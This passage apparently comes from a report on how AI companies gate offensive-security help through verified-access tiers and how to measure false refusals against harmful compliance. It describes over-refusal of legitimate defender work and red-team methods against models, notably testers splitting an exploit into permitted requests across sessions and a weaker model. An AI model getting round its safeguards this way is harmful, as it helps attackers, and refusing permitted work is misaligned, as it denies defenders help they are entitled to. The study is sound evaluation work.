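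A model can also ask about the scope of a test. The *Model Spec* allows clarifying questions when the task depends on assumptions about what the user wants, but rules out asking about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse. It makes sense to ask which servers are included if the answer changes what the agent does. Asking whether the user has permission is much less useful, since anyone can answer yes. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes asked for proof of authorisation when questioned after Jones and colleagues' tests, but documents are easy to forge.

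Finally, a model can explain why it refused. In the same tests, GPT-5.1 Codex gave only a one-line apology, while other models that refused every task in one set gave their reasons. An explanation helps a defender decide whether to rephrase an innocent question, use another tool or apply for access. The *Model Spec* calls for such explanations to be factual and not to lecture the user.

A detailed explanation of a refusal can also show an attacker what to change. OpenAI similarly notes that some policies against revealing dangerous information contain such information themselves and may have to stay confidential. When refusing, a model can still name the general category, say which parts of the job it can help with and tell the user how to apply for wider access, without identifying the detail that caused the block.

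## Verified access for security professionals

A request alone doesn't show whether a tester has permission, so AI companies have started checking users. Under tiered access, users who have proved their identity and the work they do get looser safeguards than everyone else. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all run such schemes, each launched or rebuilt in 2026.

### From application to withdrawal

An applicant first has to choose the right account, because approval covers only that one. Anthropic treats a company's Claude accounts and its developer accounts as separate organisations, so a team approved on one can still be blocked on the other. An administrator applies for the whole company and describes what the security team does.

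Applicants then prove their identity. Individuals show Anthropic a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Companies give a legal name, address and registration number. According to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, an outside provider called Persona runs the identity checks, and people can try again if a photo is blurry or a document has expired. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* explains that Persona also checks businesses for OpenAI, and OpenAI then decides whether they are eligible.

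Applicants must also show that they do security work. For Anthropic's lowest tier, a description of that work is usually enough. The company asks red teams for evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public register or certification directory. A LinkedIn profile or screenshot usually doesn't qualify.

Attackers have reason to steal approved accounts, so the companies require stronger protection for them. OpenAI requires individuals to use secure sign-in methods, including a physical security key, and disables passwords and text-message codes on their accounts. Anthropic requires multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity on top of a password. From 15 December 2026, even its lowest tier will need a type of multi-factor authentication that a fake sign-in page cannot capture.

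Approval covers particular uses, not security work in general. Anthropic's approval email of 2 September 2026, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), limited approval to what the applicant had described. OpenAI's looser safeguards stay off until an administrator turns them on for particular people or projects. In Codex, OpenAI's coding app, each user must then also turn them on, so an approved employee who forgets will get the ordinary refusals.

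Anthropic requires participants to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse. Organisations already exempt from this requirement for its strongest models can remain exempt, and the company plans to let some others store the data in cloud systems they control. OpenAI handles retention separately, and approval does not bring an exemption. Retention matters to incident responders because their files may contain a colleague's stolen password or a patient's records.

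Anthropic continues monitoring after approval and can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Until October 2026, the Cyber Verification Program offered one level of access to Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. The revised program has three tiers and adds recent Mythos models, which Anthropic had previously offered to a much smaller group. It does not include Fable, the general-release counterpart of Mythos.

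| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Incident response, malware analysis, detection engineering, confirming that flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, adversary emulation, developing exploits and offensive tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids; research into the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
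| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |
| Security controls | Multi-factor authentication and short-lived access keys | Also company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic and background checks | Also single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |

Defense Access is open to security teams, bug bounty hunters and volunteers who maintain open-source software. Anthropic expects it to suit most operators of critical infrastructure. A water company that wants help reading its logs, for example, doesn't need Specialized Access just because it runs critical infrastructure.

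Red Team Access requires much more evidence. An in-house team must show that its employer runs a serious security programme, for example with a current ISO 27001 certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. It must name the team and its leader, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance. It also needs some proof of skill, such as professional certificates, published research or a redacted test report.

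A testing firm can qualify with one recognised credential, such as accreditation from the industry body CREST or recent credit for discovering a publicly catalogued flaw. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent contract, report or client reference.

In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a service until it stops working), physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also prohibits any request that states a malicious purpose. Approved users may still find permitted work blocked by mistake.

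### Whether Red Team Access permits malware

According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, an earlier description of the programme, defenders could already apply for help with offensive security tools, so "offensive tool development" is less of a new exception to the company's ban on developing malware than it sounds. The ordinary application did not give anyone access to help with ransomware or mass data theft. The September approval email added command-and-control infrastructure to the work that stayed blocked.

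Anthropic's current list of activities prohibited in every tier doesn't include phishing simulations, malware samples or red-team tools. Its bans on extortion and on mass destruction of data would cover a criminal's use of ransomware, but they don't obviously cover a ransomware sample that a tester runs on a spare machine. However, Anthropic presents the list as a set of examples, so an activity missing from it isn't necessarily permitted.

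Command-and-control software is the tool most likely to have become available. Adversary emulation usually depends on it, and both Caldera and Cobalt Strike include it, so a red-team tier that blocked all such software would prevent members from doing much of what the tier offers. Working ransomware is less likely to be available, because Anthropic says its Usage Policy still applies in full, including the fraud section's ban on generating content for malware.

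The October revision therefore seems to have narrowed the earlier ban for vetted red teams, but Anthropic has not said by how much. A firm that needs to build something resembling malware should ask Anthropic for a written answer before promising the work to a client. The change does not clearly help a detection engineer who wants a new ransomware variant, because Defense Access covers analysing malware but not writing it.

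### Working for clients

By default, approval covers only an organisation's own code, products and systems. Most penetration testers are hired to attack other people's systems, so a testing firm needs Red Team Access and then a further approval for each service it sells.

Anthropic accepts applications for managed services, in which the applicant's own staff operate the model. The client gets finished work that the staff have reviewed, and never prompts the model or sees its raw output. Anthropic also accepts some products for defensive work that customers cannot steer, but not yet products that let customers write their own prompts. A company that serves customers without approval can lose its place in the programme.

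These rules suit a test report better than a phishing platform. If Anthropic allows the content at all, a security company's staff could probably use the model to write simulated phishing emails and deliver the finished campaign to a customer. A platform where each customer asks the model for new emails would fall into the category that is still closed.

OpenAI also bars ordinary participants from passing their access on to customers. Security vendors that want to build the models into their own products and services can instead apply to OpenAI's partner programme, described in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026).

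### From Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI began piloting Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Verified users would face fewer obstacles, and researchers who needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme. OpenAI still aimed to prevent all users, including verified ones, from stealing data, creating or deploying malware, or running destructive or unauthorised tests.

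By May, OpenAI had three levels of access. Ordinary users had GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, verified defenders had the same model with fewer classifier blocks, and a small group had GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. CyberScoop described these levels as the structure of Daybreak, OpenAI's new collection of security products and access schemes.

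In August OpenAI named the tiers Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) linked the change to how often leading models refused many defenders' requests. Blue is for malware analysis, incident response, detection engineering and similar work. At launch it removed the separate filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model itself could still refuse requests. Red gives approved organisations specialised models, trained to refuse less often, for penetration testing, red teaming and exploit development. Individuals can apply only for Blue.

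OpenAI has published three examples of how the levels differ. Two are from *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), and the third is from the August announcement, which compared a single request at all three levels.

| Request | Standard access | Middle level | Most permissive level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrate a published flaw (May) | Declined or substituted | Helped | Not shown |
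| Try the demonstration on a live server (May) | Not shown | Substituted | Helped |
| Build a tool to get past the protection on saved browser data (August) | Declined | Declined | Helped |

In the August example, the older GPT-5.5-Cyber also declined, even though only Red customers could use it, so the choice of model can matter as much as the tier. Blue's result was typical of such requests, since OpenAI's own testing found that Blue made almost no difference to the most advanced ones.

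None of the three requests mentioned a client, a contract or permission. The most permissive models helped because of who held the account, not what the user claimed. So if OpenAI approves someone it shouldn't, or a legitimate customer misuses the access, little in the conversation will reveal the problem.

### The limits on GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its risk framework. A model reaches that level if it can do either of two things without a person guiding it:

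- find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems;
- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI decided to release Astra widely but limit its advanced security work to a small group of testers, with Blue customers to follow. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that selected Daybreak organisations would get the model first and that paying customers in general would get it within days. Paying customers got Astra with its ordinary safeguards.

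OpenAI said it expected defenders to face more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. Fouad Matin, a researcher at the company, told reporters that the same abilities could help defenders fix serious weaknesses but could also make attackers more effective without safeguards (Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*).

Nearly three months later, most Blue customers were still waiting. By late November, OpenAI had set these rules:

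| Model | With Blue | With Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, with a separate approval |

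The exception for Astra helps a malware analyst at a bank with its own approved red team, but not an independent analyst doing the same work. OpenAI advised Blue customers in that position to use Astra with standard safeguards or switch to a model such as GPT-6 Sol.

The newest specialised model arrived on 5 November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. Even an organisation with Red needs separate approval to use the model, and by default its programs can reach it only from approved network addresses.

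### Google's Fairwind Program

Google announced a restricted security model in July 2026 but did not publish how it would choose who could use it, as TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) pointed out. Some of the criteria became clear in September, when Google launched the Fairwind Program with a newer model. Flynn, Google's vice-president for security and privacy, writes in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (2026) that priority goes to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and makers of widely used technology, and counts more than 650 partners.

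Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* permits dual-use tasks including authorised threat simulation, reverse engineering and malware analysis. Google checks an applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct. Partners may give access only to their internal security, incident response or penetration testing teams, must track how employees use it, and may not share or resell it.

Fairwind is mainly a programme for finding and fixing software flaws, and it has no separate tier for red teams. Organisations apply through their Google Cloud account team, and there is no published route for individuals, so a volunteer who analyses malware at weekends would do better with Defense Access or Blue.

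### Where each material falls

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing simulation | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, unless it counts as threat simulation |
| Analysing a malware sample | Defense Access | Blue | Permitted |
| Writing a malware sample | Unclear, even with Red Team Access | Not listed as a use of either tier | Not mentioned |
| Writing detection rules | Defense Access | Blue | Not mentioned |
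| Building red-team tools | Red Team Access | Red covers exploits; other tools unclear | Threat simulation permitted; building tools not mentioned |

Phishing is the oddest gap, because phishing emails are the most common of these materials and probably the least dangerous. Anthropic's programme adjusts only its cybersecurity safeguards, which do not cover social engineering without malware, so a verified user's request for a phishing email may still be blocked. A red team could have permission to develop an exploit for a client's server but be unable to get the email that starts its attack scenario.

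AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, lists a May announcement by Ironscales that it was the first email security vendor verified under Anthropic's programme. The announcement came before the revision, and a company that filters phishing may want help analysing messages more than writing them.

OpenAI's exemption for authorised testing gives an awareness team a better argument that its phishing simulations are allowed, but the answer is still unclear. Even so, a team that sends one simulation a month should hardly need a security key and an eligibility review.

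For malware, the tiers mostly match the evidence on what defenders need, because they allow analysis and rule-writing at the lowest verified level and include little about producing new samples.

### Who may be left out

Anthropic's requirements for red teams suit established companies. Two testers who left their employer last month to start a firm would fail the small-firm test until the business was a year old, unless they had one of the recognised credentials. A skilled tester who works alone cannot apply for Red Team Access or OpenAI's Red, because both are closed to individuals. A hospital that relies on an outside tester needs that tester's firm to qualify, since Anthropic wants the firm to apply.

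Anthropic also considers an organisation's location, including the local laws and the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or compel access. These are reasonable worries about a model that can find and exploit flaws, but they mean that a careful security team may be denied access because of what its government could force it to do.

The companies have replied mainly with money and with indirect access. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, which it wanted defenders to use within six months. It gave priority to US water systems, power companies, local governments and small banks, and planned to extend the offer to partner countries. Anthropic has said future expansions of Project Glasswing, its earlier scheme for the Mythos models, should cover organisations in the United States and overseas. Subsidies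 help a hospital that could get approval but couldn't afford the model, but they don't help one that would fail the checks.

Indirect access, through partners' products, could reach many more people. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic argues that the greatest risk comes from letting users steer a model directly. Someone who receives only a patch or a security alert from a partner's product has much less chance to misuse the model. The company is building Mythos into such products and has put $35 million in credits towards securing open-source software.

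That reasoning holds for patches but not for attack material, because a finished exploit is dangerous however its owner obtained it. A small organisation without approval can therefore use partner products to fix its software, but those products are less help to a small red team that needs its own tools.

Defenders also go without access while they wait for approval. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about four days, so a responder who applied for Defense Access at the start would have spent half of it waiting, even if the review met its two-day target. Anthropic reports that high demand is delaying Red Team reviews beyond two weeks. In earlier guidance, it also said that it expected to decline some eligible applicants by mistake. Defenders should apply before they have an incident and test their access once they get it.

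### Stolen accounts and dishonest insiders

Security keys and short-lived access codes make it much harder for an outsider to take over an approved account, but they do little to prevent misuse by an employee who has a key. Background checks and limits on the number of users reduce that risk. Anthropic counts every administrator of a developer account towards the limit for the two higher tiers. If an organisation exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose access until it reduces the number.

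Misuse is harder to detect inside a red team than elsewhere. An employee who attacks a former employer sends much the same requests as one who runs an authorized test on a client, and the company has told Anthropic or OpenAI to expect such requests. Their current employer can spot misuse more easily than the vendor can, because it knows which tests are under way. Kale (2026), in *The waitlist is not the control*, makes the related point that a business is not necessarily ready to use these models just because a vendor has given it access.

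Unlike the AI company, an employer can give each test its own workspace, allow connections only to the client's systems and compare the model's logs with the contract afterwards. These controls would also catch honest mistakes, which are probably more common than deliberate misuse.

A patient criminal or state group could gain access without stealing an account by setting up a real testing firm, hiring two certified people and doing a year of honest work for clients. This is still far slower and easier to trace than posing as a tester in a chat window, as the operators of GTG-1002 did. The checks will deter most fraudsters, but a government with an espionage budget could treat the cost of passing them as an ordinary expense.

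### Identity is not permission

Even perfect identity checks would not ensure that only authorised targets are attacked, because a genuine tester can still go beyond what a contract allows. Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority approves each test, but they promise this when they apply, before the tests happen. OpenAI relies on customers to define the scope of the work and counts anything beyond what was authorised as abuse.

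Neither company's published process includes a step for the owner of a target to confirm a particular test. To add one, the company could let the client register the systems and dates through its own verified account, and have the model decline work outside them. This would suit an ordinary penetration test. For a secret exercise such as TIBER, the control team could register the test without telling the bank's defenders. Registration would be slow for small jobs, though, and clients might not want an AI company to hold a list of the systems they are worried about.

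### Who decides who is a defender

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (June 2026) argued that AI companies had acquired a new kind of power over the security industry. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to its restricted Mythos model, and by then more than 200 companies and governments had it. A vendor with early access can build products that its rivals cannot match. Selective access also lets AI companies sell their models' most dangerous abilities while keeping them from the public, so their commercial and safety interests happen to coincide.

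OpenAI agrees with part of the criticism. In June it wrote that advanced defensive abilities should not be concentrated in a few hands. But when it reviews applications, it considers, among other things, whether the applicant can strengthen the wider security ecosystem, which a large vendor can show more easily than a school can.

Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access in collaboration with the US government. Some official involvement makes sense when a company wants to run test attacks on flight systems or the links between banks, since an AI company has little experience of judging such work. But it also gives the US government influence over who may use these models to test another country's power grid. Anthropic says it is working with the government to admit more organisations abroad.

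The companies also disagree about which applicants need more caution. Anthropic is warier of organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they may pass the capabilities on or put them to other uses. OpenAI mentions defence and law enforcement organisations among the 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces using Daybreak in September. OpenAI might therefore approve a contractor that Anthropic turns down. This gives a second chance to defenders who were wrongly refused, but also to applicants whom Anthropic was right to refuse.

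Membership numbers are weak evidence of how well verified access works. The companies' programme pages don't report rejection rates or how many approved accounts were stolen or misused. Rejection rates by country and organisation size would show whether small and foreign defenders are rejected more often, and the number of accounts withdrawn would give some idea of how often vetting fails.

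## Testing whether models help defenders without helping attackers

Even after users have been checked, a model and its filters still have to handle their requests. Testers can measure how well the model and filters do this by counting two kinds of mistake.

A false refusal occurs when a model or its safeguards decline a legitimate request. Harmful compliance occurs when a model gives usable help with a request it should have declined. Each mistake has its own rate:

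false refusal rate = legitimate requests refused ÷ all legitimate requests

harmful compliance rate = harmful requests that got usable help ÷ all harmful requests

A model's harmful compliance rate and false refusal rate are each almost meaningless without the other, because a model can score zero on the first by refusing every request and zero on the second by answering every request.

Merging the refusal and answer rates into one score also loses information. Suppose one model refuses 99 per cent of harmful requests and answers 80 per cent of legitimate ones, while another refuses 80 per cent and answers 99 per cent. Both average 89.5 per cent, but a hospital's incident responders would much prefer the second model, and a developer worried about ransomware would prefer the first. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced such an index, which uses five tests to measure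 how well models balance refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones. A low score is a useful warning, but a buyer still needs both rates.

The rates also depend on who decides which requests are legitimate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block. Anthropic intends to block penetration testing on Fable, so blocking an honest tester with a signed contract does not count as a false positive, although the tester would consider it a mistake.

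### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model receives 100,000 security requests in a week and 100 of them are malicious. A classifier catches 95 per cent of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 5 per cent of the rest. It stops 95 malicious requests but also blocks 4,995 of the 99,900 legitimate ones. About 98 per cent of its 5,090 blocks are errors, even though it classifies 95 per cent of requests correctly.

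This happens because malicious requests are so rare. With a different mix of users, the same classifier would look much better:

| Malicious share of 100,000 requests | Malicious requests blocked | Legitimate requests blocked | Share of blocks that are errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95 | 4,995 | 98% |
| 10% | 9,500 | 4,500 | 32% |
| 50% | 47,500 | 2,500 | 5% |

Several of Anthropic's tests use equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, as in the bottom row. This is a sensible way to estimate the two rates, but it doesn't show how often a block in everyday use is a mistake. The middle row helps explain why OpenAI gives a more cautious model to accounts it considers higher risk. If one in ten requests from those accounts is malicious, most blocks are justified.

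The classifier could still be a good one even though 98 per cent of its refusals are errors, depending on how much harm each malicious request would do if the model answered it. If a false refusal wastes $20 of somebody's time, the 4,995 false refusals cost $99,900 a week.

| Harm if the model answers one malicious request | Harm the classifier prevents | Harm from the five it misses | Worth $99,900? |
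|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $9,500 | $500 | No |
| $1,000 | $95,000 | $5,000 | Not quite |
| $20,000 | $1.9 million | $100,000 | Yes |
| $1 million | $95 million | $5 million | Easily |

The classifier breaks even at about $1,050 of prevented harm per malicious request. Harm that an attacker could do just as easily with an open-weight model should not count, because the refusal doesn't prevent it.

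Because $5 million of harm still gets through, a developer might want a stricter setting. Suppose the new setting catches 99 per cent of malicious requests but blocks 20 per cent of legitimate ones. It would stop four more malicious requests, but it would also block 14,985 more legitimate ones, at an extra cost of $299,700. The change pays for itself only if those four malicious requests would have done about $75,000 of harm each on average. A complete attack tool might well do that much harm, but one phishing email with blanks to fill in almost certainly would not.

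Developers seldom publish the figures needed to do this calculation for a real product. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) noted that this figure includes justified blocks, so it is an upper limit on the disruption rather than a false positive rate. It is also an average across all users, so the safeguards could trigger in half of a malware analyst's sessions while the average stayed below 5 per cent.

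The invented example also assumes that everyone asks only once. If an attacker tried ten wordings, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of getting through, at least one would succeed about 40 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, because a filter that catches one wording will often catch the next. Even so, testing each request only once will probably understate harmful compliance.

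Anthropic tests its safeguards with a persistent automated attacker. The attacker can call the protected model up to 400 times per task, gets feedback on which requests the safeguards blocked, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Each task has a goal that software can check, such as encrypting a directory on a practice machine, so nobody has to judge whether an answer sounds dangerous. Anthropic found Fable 5.1 about as hard to defeat as Fable 5.

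### Scale AI's two scores

A pass or fail mark doesn't show how serious a failure was. Oathout and colleagues describe a method in which Scale AI gives every conversation two scores. A grader first reads only the user's side and rates what the user asked for, because the same request looks more malicious after a dangerous answer than after a harmless one. The grader then rates how much closer the answer brought the user to doing harm.

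The two scores together determine whether a failure is P0 (critical), P1 (high) or P2 (medium). The more harmful the request, the less help it takes for the model to fail. Providing a working attack scanner is a medium failure if the user asked for a way to check their own code, but a critical one if they named somebody else's system as the target. When a request names a victim, even describing a method counts as a failure.

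Under this method, a model can fail on an innocent question. For example, a detection engineer might ask how a ransomware family spreads, and the model might respond with a working copy of it, which is dangerous and not what the engineer asked for. A test that used only malicious requests would miss this failure.

Graders score the whole conversation, so three partial answers that together make a working tool are scored as if the model had supplied the tool. This catches an attacker who splits a job within one conversation, but misses one who spreads it across several conversations or models. Anthropic's outside testers at Trajectory Labs did both. They spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get exploits for published flaws out of Fable 5.1, and never got a complete working one from that model alone. In ten sessions they divided the job into requests that Anthropic's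 rules allow, such as fixes and explanations. Four of those sessions produced a working exploit, after a less capable model had supplied the critical steps.

A grader who saw only Fable 5.1's answers might reasonably have passed them all. Anthropic expects that less capable models could have produced comparable results unaided, which would mean Fable 5.1 added little. To confirm this, someone would have to run a weaker model alone on the same four jobs and compare the results.

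To catch models that refuse too much, Scale AI writes one topic four ways and checks whether the model's caution rises with the risk. A set about ransomware, for example, might ask:

1. how ransomware locks files;
2. which log entries would reveal it;
3. for a program that locks the files on a test machine;
4. for help locking the files of a named hospital.

A sensible model answers the first two requests, follows its developer's policy on the third, and refuses the last. A model that answers all four or refuses all four is reacting to the topic. Sets like this can also show when a model refuses safer requests more often than riskier ones. The 2024 models in the student competition refused to help make systems more secure about twice as often as they refused to look for weaknesses.

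### What 1,849 prompts showed

In September 2026 Scale AI sent six models 1,849 human-written prompts covering eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Another AI model judged the answers and marked one as a violation if it was oriented toward attack and specific enough to act on.

The worst performer, an open-weight model, produced violations on 44 per cent of the prompts (more than 800). Every closed frontier model stayed under 16 per cent, and the two best were under 1 per cent (fewer than 19 prompts each). Oathout and colleagues take this gap as a reason not to refuse simple questions, since refusing to explain a port scanner denies a developer help but only leads an attacker to use another model.

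The gap between the best and worst models is large enough that it is surely real. It is less clear what the two best models achieved, because every prompt was a request for misuse, and a model that refused every security question would have scored a perfect zero. Several of the closed models that Saebo and colleagues tested refused every risky request, but they also refused many safe ones.

The test also used single prompts, so it could not apply Scale AI's own rule about judging whole conversations. An answer can also be specific enough to act on and still not work. Scale AI recommends testing a model as a coding agent that writes and runs programs, then having security experts judge what it built, which would be a better guide to the danger. Some of the open-weight model's answers may have been too vague to count towards its 44 per cent, so it did not necessarily refuse the other 56 per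 cent.

### Completion rates and willingness

An answer that Scale AI would count as a failure may count as a success in a test by OpenAI. The company's Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate measures how often a model responds to requests for exploit chains (several flaws used in sequence), ways around sign-in checks, ways to gain higher privileges on a machine, and other advanced work. OpenAI published these results in August 2026:

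| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

These figures measure the models' willingness to comply, and we can't turn them into error rates without specifying who was asking. If every request came from an approved tester doing authorised work, GPT-5.6-Cyber would have a false refusal rate of 5 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol would have one of 98.5 per cent. If every request came from a thief using a stolen Red account, GPT-5.6-Cyber would have a harmful compliance rate of 95 per cent.

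The comparison shows that requests that almost always fail on an ordinary account almost always succeed on an approved one. Whether this protects anyone depends on how well OpenAI chose which account holders to approve, and testing with prompts can't measure that.

Completion also doesn't measure the quality of the work. OpenAI ran a separate test in which an agent looked for flaws in a software project, demonstrated them and wrote them up. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI believes is because it sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. Losing that detail hurts defenders, because the programmer who fixes the flaw works from the report. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better at turning known flaws into working exploits, and at finding new flaws and judging their severity. A team with access to both might sensibly use GPT-5.6-Cyber, the more willing model, to confirm a flaw and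 GPT-5.6 Sol to explain it.

### Tests that count both errors

Early safety tests mostly ignored false refusals. Campbell and colleagues point out that HarmBench (2024) measures whether models assist with dangerous tasks and counts every refusal as good. OR-Bench, from the same year, covers only excessive refusal, while the later FORTRESS covers both harmful assistance and excessive refusal. In cybersecurity, CyberSecEval 2 introduced a "false refusal rate" on synthetic challenges. This let developers see whether a more cautious model refused more legitimate requests, but synthetic challenges may not resemble what defenders type during an attack. The study of the student competition was an attempt to fill that gap with real requests.

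Anthropic now reports both how often Claude Code, its coding agent, helps with malicious requests and how often it refuses permitted ones. The test has 61 malicious prompts, including requests to create malware, and 61 sensitive but permitted prompts, such as requests to run network scans or analyse the output of a penetration test. Anthropic ran each prompt ten times on each model.

| Model | Malicious requests not refused | Permitted requests not completed |
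|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 16.4% | 0.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 9.7% | 1.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9.3% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.3% | 3.1% |

Opus 5 was the most helpful model and the least cautious. It failed to refuse in about 100 of 610 attempts with malicious requests, and failed to complete the task in about two of 610 attempts with permitted ones. Sonnet 5's counts were about 57 and 19. These differences are uncertain because the test used few prompts. Each prompt accounts for 1.6 percentage points, so Opus 5's lower refusal rate could be due to about four prompts that the other models handled better.

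The results look worse with a realistic mix of users. At the same rates, in the example with 100 malicious requests in 100,000, Mythos 5.1 would refuse 90 malicious requests and fail on about 1,600 legitimate ones. It would probably fail on fewer legitimate requests in practice, because the permitted prompts in Anthropic's test are sensitive by design and most everyday requests are easier.

A bigger problem is that Anthropic ran this test without the extra safeguards that a model may have in public use. Nearly all the refusals that Saebo and colleagues recorded in closed models came from filters and handovers, so the test covers only the model itself, which seldom refuses. In public use, Fable 5.1 would complete fewer of a malware analyst's requests than the 98 per cent shown in the table.

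Anthropic tests the filters separately. To estimate false refusals, it sampled real security conversations with two older models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and had an AI grader pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1's filters blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's or Sonnet 5's. On a separate set of harmful examples, Fable 5.1's filters caught almost all of them.

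Real conversations are much better evidence than invented prompts, but they may still leave out some of what defenders need, because people stop asking a model for work they have learned it blocks. The AI grader might also make the same mistakes as the filters.

Sonnet 5 shows why results on harmful requests need to be reported alongside results on defensive ones. Its filters seldom interfered with defensive coding, but they missed some requests to find flaws in compiled programs, which computers can run but people cannot easily read. Anthropic's policy is to block these requests because attackers often lack the readable source code, while defenders usually have it. Anthropic accepts that some people have innocent reasons to ask, but a test based on its policy counts blocking these requests as correct.

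The same difficulty affects a test by the security company Gray Swan, whose automated attacker tried to get useful information from Fable 5.1 on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. It succeeded on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. This is a strong result for a model open to the public, but leaving 98 dual-use questions unanswered would be a serious fault in a model meant for approved red teams.

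Reducing harmful answers can increase refusals of benign requests. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on general harmful and benign requests in 16 policy areas, first without instructions and then with the standing instructions it receives on Anthropic's website. The instructions raised the share of harmless responses to harmful requests from 94.67 to 99.53 per cent, and the refusal rate on benign requests from zero to 0.34 per cent. Few developers would reject that trade-off, but if very few requests are harmful, the extra refusals could outnumber the harmful answers prevented.

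Better training can reduce both errors at once. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refused fewer harmless ones. The overview gives no figures, and the requests covered many subjects besides security. Astra is also more cautious with accounts that OpenAI considers high risk, so its false refusal rate depends on the account. Tests run from an ordinary account therefore can't show how Astra would treat an incident responder whose account was wrongly flagged.

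### Whether the help was any use

A model can answer a legitimate request without helping the defender. Campbell and colleagues propose that developers measure how safeguards affect people's performance at work, as well as counting refusals. Answers can be judged by their effect on that work too. Training material is useful if staff handle later attacks better, and a detection rule is useful if it catches real attacks without giving analysts too many false alarms.

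Some tests come close to this. Chakraborty and colleagues ran AI-written detection rules against recordings of staged attacks, and *Bridging Expertise Gaps* measured how well people spotted intrusions with a model's help. Both evaluated a defensive result rather than whether the model attempted the task.

In a case from outside the laboratory, OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to examine V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and found two previously unknown flaws that an attacker could have combined. OpenAI's researchers confirmed the findings and reported them to Google, which fixed the high-severity flaw at the start of the chain. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps, told OpenAI that the model took less than a day to do work that its predecessors had failed to complete in several weeks of on-and-off attempts.

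OpenAI chose both examples, and neither has a comparison group, so they can't show how much sooner the model found anything than skilled people would have with other tools. Both also concern research into software flaws, so they don't show whether model-written phishing simulations, malware samples or red-team tools leave an organisation better defended.

### A test for each kind of material

Researchers could test whether a model helps defenders without helping attackers by using measures they already use. For each type of attack material, they would compare the model's help with the best alternative available to a defender, and do the same for an attacker.

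| | Phishing simulation | Malware sample or substitute | Red-team tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to compare it with | Equally hard emails from a vendor's library | Detection built only from existing samples | An established tool such as Caldera |
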